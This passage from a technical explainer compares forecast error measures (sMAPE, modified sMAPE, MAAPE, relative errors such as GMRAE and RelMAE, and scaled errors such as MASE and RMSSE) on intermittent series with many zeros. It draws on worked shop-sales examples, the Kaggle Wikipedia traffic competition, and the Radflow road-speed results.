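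Even predictable spikes in views were hard to exploit. Almeida extracted the dates mentioned in about 9,500 English articles and found that views rose around those dates, such as a celebrity's birthday. Raising the forecasts for those days slightly improved the score on these pages but had almost no effect on the overall score.

Artur Suilin won, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists Suilin's repository as the "1st place solution". Suilin explains the method in *How it works*, a document in the repository. The method uses a recurrent neural network that reads a page's history day by day and then forecasts recursively. The network also receives the views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier, so it doesn't have to keep them in memory. Suilin trained it three times from different random starting points, saved ten versions from each run and averaged the forecasts of all thirty. Almeida's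 worry about complex models was evidently unfounded in this case.

Suilin applies two steps to the network's output that suit sMAPE well. One replaces negative forecasts with 0. A negative forecast has an sMAPE of 200 whatever the actual value, because the absolute error equals the sum of the two absolute values. A forecast of 0 also scores 200 if the page has visitors, but scores 0 if it has none, so the replacement can lower the error but never raise it.

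The other step is to round every forecast to the nearest whole number. Suppose the network forecasts 0.3 views for a page that gets either no view or one view a day. Without rounding, the error is 200 on days with no view and 107.7 on days with one. Rounding the forecast to 0 changes these errors to 0 and 200, which lowers the average error if more than about 32% of the days have no views. But rounding discards the original forecast of 0.3, which may well have been a more accurate prediction of average traffic.

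### Training a network on sMAPE

Suilin could not train the network on sMAPE directly. Training adjusts a neural network in the direction that lowers its error, based on how the error changes when the forecast moves slightly. When the actual value is 0, sMAPE is 200 for every forecast except 0, where it is undefined. Lowering the forecast from 5 to 4 or from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the error unchanged, so the error gives no indication that a lower forecast is better.

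Suilin therefore trained on a smoothed version, in which the divisor cannot fall below a floor. Later papers call it modified sMAPE:

modified sMAPE = (1/n) × the sum of 200 × |y − f| / max(|y| + |f| + 0.1, 0.6)

Suilin also mentions adding 1 to the actual value and the forecast, taking logarithms and using the absolute difference. For small misses on large values, this nearly equals sMAPE. With an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 110, the sMAPE is 9.5% and the difference of the logarithms (without adding 1) is 0.095. The median minimises the average absolute difference of logarithms, which also helps to explain why medians did well in the competition. The table compares the errors for a day with an actual value of 0.

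| Forecast | sMAPE | Modified sMAPE | Difference of logarithms × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 100 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 166.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 181.8 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 198.0 | 239.8 |

Modified sMAPE rises steeply but steadily as the forecast increases from 0, so a network trained on it can learn to lower its forecasts on days without views. Above a forecast of 1, modified sMAPE is almost flat, whereas the difference of logarithms keeps growing and still gives different errors for forecasts of 1 and 10.

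### Modified sMAPE as a score

Researchers soon began using Suilin's training formula to rank methods. *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2020) used it for the two of its six datasets that contain zeros, Wikipedia traffic and San Francisco road traffic, and ordinary sMAPE for the other four. It reports all six results under the heading "sMAPE", so the numbers in one row come from two formulas.

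Modified sMAPE needs no convention for 0/0, because when the actual value and the forecast are both 0, the error is 0 divided by 0.6, which is 0. In the shop example, A's only miss is on day 12, with an error of 200 × 2 / 2.1 = 190.5, so its average over the four days is 47.6. B has an error of 200 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 171.4 on each day without a sale and 200 × 1.4 / 2.7 = 103.7 on day 12, for an average of 154.5. Ordinary sMAPE with 0/0 counted as 0 gives similar averages, 50 and 176.9, and the same ranking.

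The floor of 0.6 applies only if the actual value and the forecast add up to less than 0.5. With page views, this requires an actual value of 0 and a forecast below 0.5. The floor greatly reduces the penalty for small fractional forecasts. On a day without views, a forecast of 0.1 scores 33.3 instead of 200. But if the forecasts are also whole numbers, as Suilin's were after rounding, the floor applies only when both values are 0, where it prevents an undefined result. Otherwise the two measures are close, and small misses are still penalized severely. A forecast of one view on a day with none scores 181.8 out of a possible 200.

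Hewamalage and colleagues raise several objections to the measure, although one of them, Bergmeir, had co-written the study of weekly forecasts that used it. The most practical is that a fixed floor cannot suit series on different scales. A floor of 0.6 is negligible for a series that reaches 1,000, but it replaces much of the divisor for one whose values all lie between 0 and 1.

A change of units shows the effect. Suppose a region has 200 visitors and the forecast was 100.

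| Unit | Actual value | Forecast | sMAPE | Modified sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| Thousands of visitors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Millions of visitors | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 66.7 | 0.03 |

The forecast is equally bad in all three rows, but in the last one it looks nearly perfect. The main reason for using percentages was that they don't depend on units, but modified sMAPE does depend on them when values are small. This matters little for page views, which are always whole numbers. It matters much more for rates and shares, such as the San Francisco data, which record the share of time that vehicles occupy a stretch of road. Godahewa and colleagues aggregated the hourly figures into weekly ones before scoring. If they had scored an hourly forecast of 0.10 against an actual rate of 0.05, modified sMAPE would have been 16.7, while ordinary sMAPE would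 have been 66.7.

The other main objection to modified sMAPE is about which forecast scores best. The mean of the possible future values has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error, so a user can choose the measure that fits the purpose. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that modified sMAPE leads to a biased version of the mean or median, because it treats all errors below a threshold by a different rule. They add that nobody has worked out the measure's statistical properties.

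This objection to modified sMAPE is correct, but ordinary sMAPE is hardly better on series with zeros. Suppose a product sells 0 units on 40% of days, 1 unit on 30% and 10 units on 30%. The median is 1 and the mean is 3.3. The expected sMAPE is 129 for a forecast of 1 and 120 for a forecast of 0, so 0 scores better even though it is neither the mean nor the median. Modified sMAPE gives 121 and 114, so 0 again scores better. The objection is therefore more a reason to avoid both measures on such data than to prefer ordinary sMAPE.

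### Road speeds in Shenzhen

Tran, Mathews and colleagues (2021) report the same kind of reversal as in the shop example, but with real data and trained models. Their paper, *Radflow*, describes a neural network of the same name for series that influence one another, such as the traffic on connected roads. One of their datasets contains the speeds on 156 roads in Shenzhen, measured every 15 minutes in January 2015, and the task was to forecast the last hour.

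No model beat the naive forecast on sMAPE. Radflow's sMAPE was much worse than the naive forecast's, although its MAE was lower. Tran and colleagues found that 28% of the test values were exactly 0, often several in a row. They then rescored all the methods on the non-zero values only.

| Method | sMAPE, all values | sMAPE, non-zero values | MAE, all values | MAE, non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
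| Naive forecast | 45.8 | 49.6 | 2.81 | 3.68 |
| Radflow without the road network | 80.2 | 32.7 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| T-GCN (an earlier neural network) | 80.5 | 33.1 | 3.52 | 3.15 |
| Radflow | 77.5 | 29.0 | 2.51 | 2.52 |

Without the zeros, the naive forecast falls from first place to last on sMAPE, and Radflow moves into first. Radflow has the lowest MAE with or without the zeros. The test covers only 624 values (four time steps on 156 roads), but the differences are large.

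The reversal came from the errors on zeros. If Radflow scored 200 on the 28% of values that were 0 and averaged 29.0 on the rest, its overall sMAPE would be 76.9, close to the reported 77.5, so it must have received the maximum error on practically every zero. The same calculation for the naive forecast gives an average error of about 36 on the zeros, so it was exactly right on roughly four out of five. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, which was correct whenever a road's speed was 0 and stayed at 0.

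The naive forecast was more accurate than Radflow when the actual speed was 0. The two MAE columns give an average error on those values of about 0.6 for the naive forecast and about 2.5 for Radflow. Radflow's average error was also about 2.5 on the non-zero values, yet its sMAPE was about seven times as high on the zeros.

Radflow's training probably contributed. Tran and colleagues trained their models on sMAPE itself, which, as Suilin had noted, does not reward a network for lowering its forecast when the actual value is 0. They also had the models forecast logarithms and converted the results back, which produces very small numbers more readily than exact zeros. Rounding would have turned some of these forecasts into zeros, but probably not most of them, since the forecasts missed the zeros by 2.5 on average.

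Leaving zeros out of the score is correct if they mark intervals in which no speed was measured. If they mean that traffic was standing still, leaving them out removes the situations that a traffic forecast should warn about. Tran and colleagues report the score both with and without zeros, which at least shows how much excluding them changes the result.

The Radflow paper avoided the problem in its own collection of Wikipedia pages by removing every page that averaged fewer than 100 views a day. On the remaining pages, sMAPE works as intended, and no method gains an advantage by predicting zeros exactly. The naive forecast scores 22.5 and Radflow about 16.

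Forecasters still use sMAPE on the full Kaggle data, which includes obscure pages as well as busy ones. In *Forecasting 145,000 Time Series in 7 Minutes with TimeGPT*, the forecasting company Nixtla reports that its pretrained model TimeGPT beat a strong statistical baseline by 18.8% on sMAPE across all 145,063 series. On data with many obscure pages, part of such a gap can come from how often each method forecasts exactly 0, so two lines of code that round and clip the forecasts could change the gap.

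### MAAPE

Kim and Kim proposed another fix in 2016, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE). It divides by the actual value, as MAPE does, but then takes the arctangent of the result. The arctangent barely changes small numbers and levels off at π/2, or about 1.57, for very large ones. A miss of 5% becomes 0.05, and a miss of 94,900% becomes 1.57. For the Wikipedia page with the faulty tenth day, the MAAPE is about 0.20, and that day outweighs the other nine by less than it does in the MAPE.

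MAAPE converts an infinite percentage error to π/2, so forecast B in the shop example now has a score on all four days, with an average of 1.33. Forecast A still has 0/0 on three days, and its MAAPE is 0.20 if those days count as 0 and 0.79 if they are dropped. Unlike with sMAPE, A has the lower error under both conventions, because MAAPE assigns only half its maximum error to a forecast of 0 on a day with a sale.

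MAAPE is undefined when the actual value and the forecast are both 0. On a day without sales, it gives the maximum error to a forecast of 0.1 and to a forecast of 1,000. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore group it with MAPE and sMAPE as inconsistent at zero.

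## Errors measured relative to a simple forecast

A relative error divides a method's error by the error of a simple forecast, usually the naive one. Unlike a percentage error, it can be calculated for a day without sales, as long as the simple forecast is wrong that day. On intermittent series, however, the naive forecast is often exactly right, as is any method that forecasts 0. When the naive forecast is exactly right, the divisor is zero and the relative error is undefined.

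### Definitions

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, proposed the relative absolute error as a measure that practitioners would find easy to understand. In their example, the actual value is 115, a method forecasts 120 and the naive forecast is 105. The method misses by 5 and the naive forecast by 10, so the relative error is 0.5. With e for the method's miss and b for the naive forecast's miss:

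relative error = |e| / |b|

A ratio below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the naive forecast. The ratio has no units, and it partly adjusts for how hard the period was to forecast. When sales suddenly jump, all forecasts miss by a lot, but the ratio still shows whether the method missed by less than the naive forecast.

There are three common ways to average the relative errors of n periods:

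- The mean relative absolute error (MRAE) is their ordinary mean.
- The median relative absolute error (MdRAE) is their median.
- The geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE) is the n-th root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of the mean of their logarithms.

The arithmetic mean of error ratios can make each of two methods look worse than the other, a problem the geometric mean avoids. Suppose method 1 misses by 1 and 2 units on two days, and method 2 misses by 2 and 1. Dividing method 1's misses by method 2's gives 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so method 1 looks 25% worse. Dividing the other way round also gives a mean of 1.25, which makes method 2 look 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, note that GMRAE is the only one of these measures whose ranking never depends on which method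 serves as the benchmark.

Armstrong and Collopy also tested how reliably different measures rank forecasting methods. They split 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the first M competition into five subsamples and compared each measure's rankings of 11 to 13 methods across the subsamples. The average rank correlation was 0.58 for MdRAE, 0.53 for GMRAE and 0.50 for MAPE, but only 0.20 for the root mean squared error. They recommended GMRAE for tuning a method and MdRAE for choosing between methods when few series are available. These economic and demographic figures seldom equal a forecast exactly, so the test is weak evidence for daily counts with many zeros.

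### The shop example

In the shop example, the naive forecast is 1 every day and actual sales are 0, 2, 0 and 0. The naive forecast misses by 1 each day, so each relative error equals the amount by which the method itself misses.

| | Forecast A (always 0) | Forecast B (always 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative errors | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.6, 1.4, 0.6, 0.6 |
| MRAE | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| MdRAE | 0 | 0.6 |
| GMRAE | 0 | 0.74 |

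A's GMRAE is 0, a perfect score, because a single factor of 0 makes the product 0. A method that was right on day 11 and wrong by 1,000 units on each of the other days would also score 0. In their survey of error measures, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the same effect occurs across series, so a model can be perfect on one series, do badly on all the others and still rank first.

### When the naive forecast is exactly right

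Suppose the history ends one day earlier, on day 9, when the shop sold nothing. The test period is then days 10 to 13, and the naive forecast is 0 for each of those days. Forecast B, the mean of the nine days, is about 0.56.

| | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Miss of the naive forecast | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Relative error of A | 1 | 0/0 | 1 | 0/0 |
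| Relative error of B | 0.44 | infinite | 0.72 | infinite |

All three averages are undefined for A and infinite for B. The two problematic days are the ones without sales, on which A was exactly right. Leaving them out gives an MRAE of 1 for A and 0.58 for B, so B looks much better, although both have an MAE of 0.75 over the four days. Like a MAPE that skips zeros, this favours high forecasts. A forecast of 2 units every day would have an MRAE of 0.5, lower than both A and B.

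The naive forecast can also be exactly right without any zeros. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, computed the usual measures for three real series, and many of the measures were infinite or undefined. Two of the series, the monthly sales of a lubricant and the returns on Disney shares, contain zeros. In the third, from the M3 competition, the cause was consecutive equal observations. Two successive values of 500 give the naive forecast an error of 0, just as two zeros do, but repeated values are much more common in intermittent series.

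A very small error in the naive forecast also distorts the MRAE. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, compared the naive forecast with 22 other methods on the first six forecast steps of the 3,003 M3 series. They left out periods in which the naive forecast was exactly right. Even so, the other methods had MRAEs between 1.41 and 3.21, so the naive forecast, whose MRAE is always 1, ranked first. It ranked last on five of the eight other measures. Theta, a statistical method that ranked first on most measures, had an MRAE of 2.06 but a GMRAE of 0.72. Chen and colleagues attributed the MRAE ranking to extremely large ratios in periods when the naive forecast's error was very small.

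### Long horizons and many series

In their study of recurrent networks, Hewamalage and colleagues write that the geometric mean can bring GMRAE close to zero, especially when the horizon is very long and there are many series, as in NN5 and the Wikipedia data. They cite Chen and colleagues, who instead object that one extremely small error can dominate GMRAE, as one huge error can, and that exact zeros have to be left out. Chen and colleagues do not link the problem to the horizon or the number of series. In their own test, each method had 18,018 errors (six steps for each of 3,003 series), and GMRAE ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 after they removed the zeros.

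The number of errors does not by itself affect the GMRAE, because the n-th root offsets the number of factors in the product. NN5 has 6,216 errors per method (111 series over 56 days). If every relative error is 0.9, the product of ten of them is 0.35 and the product of 6,216 is about 10^−284, but the GMRAE is 0.9 in both cases. A single small error has less influence when there are more errors. If one relative error is 0.0001 and the rest are 0.9, the GMRAE is 0.36 with ten errors and 0.899 with 6,216.

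An error of exactly 0 is different because it makes the GMRAE 0 however many other errors are included, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of forecasts. Suppose one forecast in 1,000 is exactly right, independently of the others. The chance of an exact hit is about 5% for one cash machine over 56 days, but 99.8% for NN5 as a whole. A GMRAE over all the errors would be 0 for almost every method and could not rank them. Hewamalage and colleagues are therefore right to distrust GMRAE on such data, but the reason is that exact hits make it 0 rather than just small.

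Rounding makes a forecast much more likely to equal the actual value. An unrounded forecast of a cash machine's withdrawals will rarely match the actual amount. Page views are whole numbers, and Hewamalage and colleagues rounded their forecasts for whole-number data, as Suilin did in the Kaggle competition. On a page with no more than one view a day, a rounded forecast may be exactly right most of the time. The naive forecast will often be exactly right too. The full Wikipedia collection would therefore produce some relative errors of 0, some that are infinite and some of 0/0, and their product is undefined.

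Long horizons can also produce a GMRAE of 0 through a programming error. Standard floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values below about 10^−324. The product of 6,216 relative errors of 0.8 is about 10^−602, so a program that multiplies the errors and then takes the root returns 0. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives the correct 0.8.

### Removing or capping extreme ratios

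The simplest fix is to remove relative errors that are zero, infinite or undefined. Chen and colleagues did this for GMRAE and lost only 0.5% of the M3 errors. On intermittent series it would remove far more, and it discards a method's best forecasts. In the original shop example, with a naive forecast of 1, removing A's three zeros leaves only the relative error of 2 on day 12. A's GMRAE rises from 0 to 2, so B now has the lower error, at 0.74.

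Armstrong and Collopy instead winsorized the ratios, replacing values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10. This keeps every period that has a ratio, but 0/0 still needs a separate rule. With their limits, A's GMRAE in the original example is 0.04 instead of 0.

The choice of limits is an open issue, and it can determine how methods rank. Suppose method 1 is exactly right in one period out of ten and has errors 20% larger than the naive forecast's in the other nine, while method 2 has errors 10% smaller than the naive forecast's in all ten.

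| Lower limit | GMRAE of method 1 | GMRAE of method 2 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | Method 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.90 | Method 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Method 2 |

Capping also does not stop a few very small errors from offsetting a very large one, which is a more basic weakness of GMRAE. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 10 units on each of four days, and a method misses by 1, 1, 1 and 100. The relative errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 10, all within Armstrong and Collopy's limits, and the GMRAE is 0.32. The method appears about three times as accurate as the naive forecast, although its average miss is 25.75 units, compared with 10 for the naive forecast. Armstrong and Collopy note that relative measures treat a reduction in error from 40 to 20 as equal to one from 10 to 5. They therefore consider such measures unsuitable for most management decisions, where costs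 depend on the size of the miss.

### UMBRAE and mean-based errors

Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no trimming. They add the method's own miss to the divisor:

bounded relative error = |e| / (|e| + |b|)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 when the method and the naive forecast miss by the same amount. Chen and colleagues also set 0/0 to 0.5, since both forecasts were exactly right. They average the bounded errors and convert the average, m, back to a ratio, which they call the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error:

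UMBRAE = m / (1 − m)

A value of 1 again means the method is about as accurate as the naive forecast. On the M3 data, UMBRAE ranked the methods almost exactly as GMRAE did, with a rank correlation of 0.995, and Chen and colleagues did not have to remove any errors. However, the bound compresses large differences. If a method's errors follow the same normal distribution as the naive forecast's but are twice as large, UMBRAE is about 1.67 instead of 2.

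Chen and colleagues admit one drawback, which is that when the naive forecast is exactly right, the bounded error is 1 for any forecast that is even slightly wrong. The table shows this effect in the shop example, with a forecast of 0.001 added.

| | Always 0 | Always 0.001 | Mean of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRAE, history ends on day 10 (naive forecast 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| UMBRAE, history ends on day 9 (naive forecast 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.14 |
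| MAE, history ends on day 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the shorter history, the three forecasts have the same MAE, but raising the forecast from 0 to 0.001 triples the UMBRAE. Ordinary sMAPE has the same fault on days without sales. UMBRAE can be infinite if a page has no views on the last day of the history and none in the test period. The naive forecast is then always right, and a forecast of 0.001 has a bounded error of 1 every day, so the average m is 1 and the conversion divides by 0.

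Chen and colleagues suggest that the drawback may not matter for most real data, and they consider bounded errors more appropriate than sMAPE for intermittent demand. But the naive forecast is exactly right most often on intermittent series, so their good results on M3 may not hold for those series.

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, keep the formula but replace each day's actual sales with the average demand at that time when computing the errors of both the tested method and the naive forecast. Over all 14 days of the original shop example, average sales are 0.57 units a day. Forecast A misses this by 0.57, B by 0.03 and the naive forecast by 0.43, so GMRAE becomes 1.33 for A and 0.07 for B. The divisor is rarely 0, because average demand is seldom a whole number, and the all-zero forecast no longer wins. However,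 average demand is known only in simulations. On real data it has to be estimated, for example with a moving average, and the estimate favours methods that resemble it. B's score is near-perfect here because B is an average of most of the same days.

### Ratios of averages

Averaging the absolute errors before dividing avoids most of these problems. The relative mean absolute error (RelMAE) is the method's MAE divided by the naive forecast's MAE over the same test period. In the original shop example, RelMAE is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, the same as the MRAE, because the naive forecast is off by 1 every day. With the shorter history, RelMAE is 1 for both, reflecting their equal MAEs, whereas the averages of ratios were infinite or undefined. An exact hit lowers RelMAE only slightly, and the method with absolute errors of 1, 1, 1 and 100 has a RelMAE of about 2.6, compared with a GMRAE of 0.32.

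The divisor is 0 only if the naive forecast is right in every period of the test. Prestwich and colleagues call this rare, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn in their survey that it is likely when the horizon is very short and the series intermittent. For example, if a product sells on 10% of days, independently from day to day, the chance that it does not sell on the last day of the history or during the test is 4.7% for a 28-day horizon and 0.25% for a 56-day horizon. The naive forecast is then perfect. A longer horizon therefore makes a divisor of 0 in RelMAE less likely, but a GMRAE of 0 more likely.

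To combine many series, Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, take a geometric mean of the RelMAEs, in which each series counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. With r for the RelMAE of a series and n for its number of forecasts:

AvgRelMAE = exp(sum of n × ln r / sum of n)

Davydenko and Fildes used the AvgRelMAE to judge whether staff at a maker of household and personal-care products improved the company's statistical forecasts by adjusting them. The data covered 412 products and 6,882 monthly forecasts, of which staff had changed 4,779. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9%, which suggests that they made the forecasts worse. But the AvgRelMAE was 0.90 with the statistical forecast as the benchmark, which means the adjustments reduced the MAE by an average of 10%. Davydenko and Fildes trust the second result more because months with little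 demand had produced extreme percentage errors.

Davydenko and Fildes also consider AvgRelMAE suitable for intermittent demand, provided that every MAE is greater than 0. Their data easily met this condition because only 4% of months had no demand and fewer than 1% of the statistical forecasts were exactly right. Daily sales of slow-moving products often don't meet it. If a product sells on 5% of days, the naive forecast has an MAE of 0 over a 28-day test with a probability of about 23%. Davydenko and Fildes recommend removing the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted log ratios, which would not be enough for a collection of such products.

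The geometric mean also brings back the problem of exact hits, now for whole series instead of single days. If a product sells on the last day of the history but not during the test, the all-zero forecast has a RelMAE of 0 for that product. Without trimming, this alone makes the forecast's AvgRelMAE 0 for the entire collection. Adding up the errors of all the series before dividing would prevent this, but the series with the largest numbers would then dominate the result, as they do in a raw average. Scaled errors such as MASE keep a separate divisor for each series but calculate it from the history, which is usually much longer than the test period, so the divisor is less likely to be 0.

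## Scaled errors such as MASE and RMSSE

Relative errors fail when the naive forecast is exactly right in the test period. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler avoided this by dividing a method's average absolute error by the naive forecast's average absolute error over the entire history. They named the result the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). A single zero error hardly changes an average over hundreds of days, so MASE gives a finite score on most intermittent series. It fails when the history hardly ever changes, and it is easy to misread when the forecast horizon is long.

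### Definitions

Suppose the history has n values. The naive forecast for each period is the value before it, so its miss in period t is |y(t) − y(t−1)|. The first value has no predecessor, which leaves n − 1 misses. Their average is the scale:

scale = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of |y(t) − y(t−1)| for t = 2 to n

MASE = MAE in the test period / scale

For seasonal data, the scale usually comes from the seasonal naive forecast. It then compares values m periods apart, with m = 7 for a weekly pattern in daily data, and averages n − m misses. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) has the same structure but uses squared misses:

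RMSSE = √(average squared miss in the test period / average squared naive miss in the history)

Neither measure depends on units, because changing the units multiplies the forecast error and the scale by the same factor. A forecast that is 10 units too high also counts as much as one that is 10 units too low, which is not true of MAPE or sMAPE.

Scaling by the naive or the seasonal naive error changes the score. The cash machine from the earlier example had withdrawals of 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 10 thousand pounds in one week and 12, 12, 12, 12, 24, 24 and 12 in the next. The naive scale is 3.5 and the seasonal scale is 2.6, so a method with an MAE of 2 has a MASE of 0.57 on the first and 0.78 on the second. If a paper does not name its scale, readers cannot compare its MASE with any other.

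### Why the scale comes from the history

Hyndman and Koehler objected to both kinds of relative measure. Ratios of single errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the naive forecast's error can be arbitrarily close to 0. Ratios of average errors, such as RelMAE, need several forecasts of the same series, so they cannot measure accuracy at a single step, like day 7 alone. A scale calculated from the series' history avoids both problems. It is the same for every test period of a series, and anyone can calculate it before the first forecast is due.

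Hyndman and Koehler compared the historical mean, the naive forecast and two forms of exponential smoothing, one with a trend, on each of the three real series mentioned earlier. They concluded that MASE was the only measure they tried that was usable on these series. Three series can't show how often the other measures fail, but Hyndman and Koehler argue that these series aren't unusual, since zeros, negative values and repeated observations are all common. They recommended MASE as the standard and advised against every measure that the M and M3 competitions had used.

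Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, gives a statistical argument for scaled errors. Economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether one method's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. The test requires errors whose averages and variances behave regularly. Franses shows that scaled errors meet this requirement, while several other measures do not.

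### The shop example

The shop's history was 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1. From one day to the next, sales changed by 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 1 units. These nine changes add up to 11, so the scale is 11/9, or 1.22. Their squares add up to 27, so the average squared change is 3.

| | Forecast A (always 0) | Forecast B (always 0.6) | Naive forecast (always 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
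| MASE | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Average squared miss | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A has the better MASE and B the better RMSSE because absolute errors favour a forecast near the median, which is 0 here, while squared errors favour one near the mean. The scale doesn't cause this reversal, since it is the same for every forecast within a row.

If the history ends on day 9, the naive forecast is 0, and the relative errors on the two test days without sales are infinite or undefined. The MASE scale changes only slightly, from 1.22 to 1.25. Forecasts A and B both have an MAE of 0.75 over the next four days, so both have a MASE of 0.6.

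All the MASE values in the table are below 1, but this is easy to achieve on an intermittent series. The naive forecast is wrong twice for each isolated sale, first on the day of the sale and again on the following day, when it predicts another. Suppose a product sells one unit on a share p of days, independently from day to day. The scale is then about 2p(1 − p), and the MAE of the all-zero forecast is p, so its MASE is 1/(2(1 − p)). For a product that sells on 5% of days, this is 0.53, so a forecast that contains no information about the product appears almost twice as accurate as the naive one.

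### When the scale is zero or nearly zero

The scale is 0 if the history never changes, for example because a page had no visitors. In their survey of error measures, Hewamalage and colleagues consider this rare but possible for short intermittent series. If a product has a 5% chance of selling each day, independently of other days, the chance of no sales is 24% over 28 days and 0.7% over 96 days, the length of the shortest M5 series. Over 735 days, the length of the NN5 series, it is practically zero.

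The seasonal scale can be 0 even when the series varies. A shop that sells five units every day except Sunday, when it is closed, has a naive scale of about 1.4 but a seasonal scale of 0, because every week is the same.

Very small scales are more dangerous because they produce a number that looks valid. Suppose a Wikipedia page had one view in 100 days, and it wasn't on the first or last day. Of the 99 day-to-day changes in views, two have a size of 1 and the rest are 0, so the scale is 2/99, or about 0.02. If the page then draws 20 views a day, a forecast of 0 has a MASE of 990.

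In an average over 1,000 pages, that one page would account for half the total if the other 999 each had a MASE of 1. Raising its forecast from 0 to 1 view would lower the average by about 0.05, as much as a 5% improvement on all the other pages. RMSSE reduces the effect because it takes a square root, and the forecast of 0 has an RMSSE of 141.

Even a single sale during the test period can produce a high scaled error. If a product sold one unit in 1,941 days and sells one more during a 28-day test, the all-zero forecast has an MAE of only 1/28, but its MASE is about 35 and its RMSSE is 5.9.

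Davydenko and Fildes observed extreme scaled errors in their data on household and personal-care products and expect small divisors mainly in short series. They advise against removing or capping the extreme values. Scaled errors have a long tail on only one side, so cutting it off systematically lowers the average.

They also object that MASE averages ratios arithmetically, which, as with MRAE, makes the naive forecast look better than it is. This matters when a reader compares a single MASE with 1, but matters less when comparing two methods, because both have the same divisor on every series. Each method's MASE is then a weighted sum of its MAEs, with more weight on series with smaller scales.

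### What software does with a scale of zero

Forecasting software handles zero scales in different ways, and the choice can determine whether a benchmark has a usable average. In the Python library Darts, the function described in Darts' *Metrics* stops with an error if every value in the history equals the value one season earlier. This is the safest choice for a single series, but one web page with no visits can stop the scoring of a whole collection.

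In another Python library, aeon, the function *mean_absolute_scaled_error* returns "a large value instead of inf" for a flat history. The function of the same name in the related library sktime does the same. A natural way to get such a value is to replace the 0 in the denominator with a tiny constant. If the constant is about 2.2 × 10^−16, the precision of standard floating-point numbers, an MAE of 1 becomes a MASE of about 4.5 × 10^15. The average over the collection is then finite, but it depends almost entirely on the flat series.

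The source code of AutoGluon, a machine-learning library originally from Amazon, describes MASE and RMSSE as undefined for constant series but does not check for such series before dividing. The name of its averaging function, "_safemean", suggests that the function excludes infinite and undefined results. Excluding these series is fairer than excluding the 0/0 days in sMAPE. The scale depends only on the history, so every method is scored on the same series and none loses credit for its exact forecasts. However, the average then omits performance on series such as unvisited pages that suddenly attract readers, which are among the hardest to forecast.

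yardstick, a package for the language R, uses a different scale by default. Its function receives only the actual values and forecasts from the test period, so it calculates the naive forecast's misses there unless the user supplies the figure from the history. In the shop example, sales in the test period were 0, 2, 0 and 0, with an average change of 4/3. The MASE is then 0.38 for A and 0.60 for B, instead of 0.41 and 0.65. The ranking on one series stays the same, but a scale of 0 becomes much more common. If a product sells on 5% of days, about 24% of 28-day test periods have no sales, and each of them has a scale of 0 however varied the history was.

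Even where the scale is positive, RMSSE has more than one definition. The M5 organisers took the square root for each series and then averaged the results. AutoGluon averages the squared scaled errors over all series and then takes the square root. Suppose method 1 has an RMSSE of 0.5 on one series and 2.0 on another, and method 2 has 1.3 on both. With equal weights, averaging the roots gives 1.25 for method 1 and 1.30 for method 2. Taking the root at the end gives 1.46 for method 1 and 1.30 for method 2, which reverses the ranking.

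### Short and unrepresentative histories

A scale computed from a short history averages only a few numbers, so it varies a lot by chance. The shortest yearly tourism series has seven values and so only six changes. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured this variation by simulating the same kind of series many times. For one seasonal process, the seasonal scale's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.33 with 24 monthly values, which give 12 seasonal differences, and 0.09 with 200 values.

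A coefficient of 0.33 means that the scale is often a third too high or too low. A forecast with a MASE of 1 under the average scale would then score 0.75 or 1.5. More data do not always reduce this variation. For another process, whose level, trend and seasonal pattern all drift, the coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length from 24 to 200 values. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore treat absolute MASE values in these cases as imprecise. They place more trust in the ratio of two methods' scores on the same series, because both scores have the same divisor.

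These simulated series contained no zeros. Sparse series need a longer history for the same precision, because only the active days carry information about the scale. If a page has an independent 5% chance of getting one view each day, and otherwise gets none, the scale estimated from 100 days has a coefficient of variation of about 0.43.

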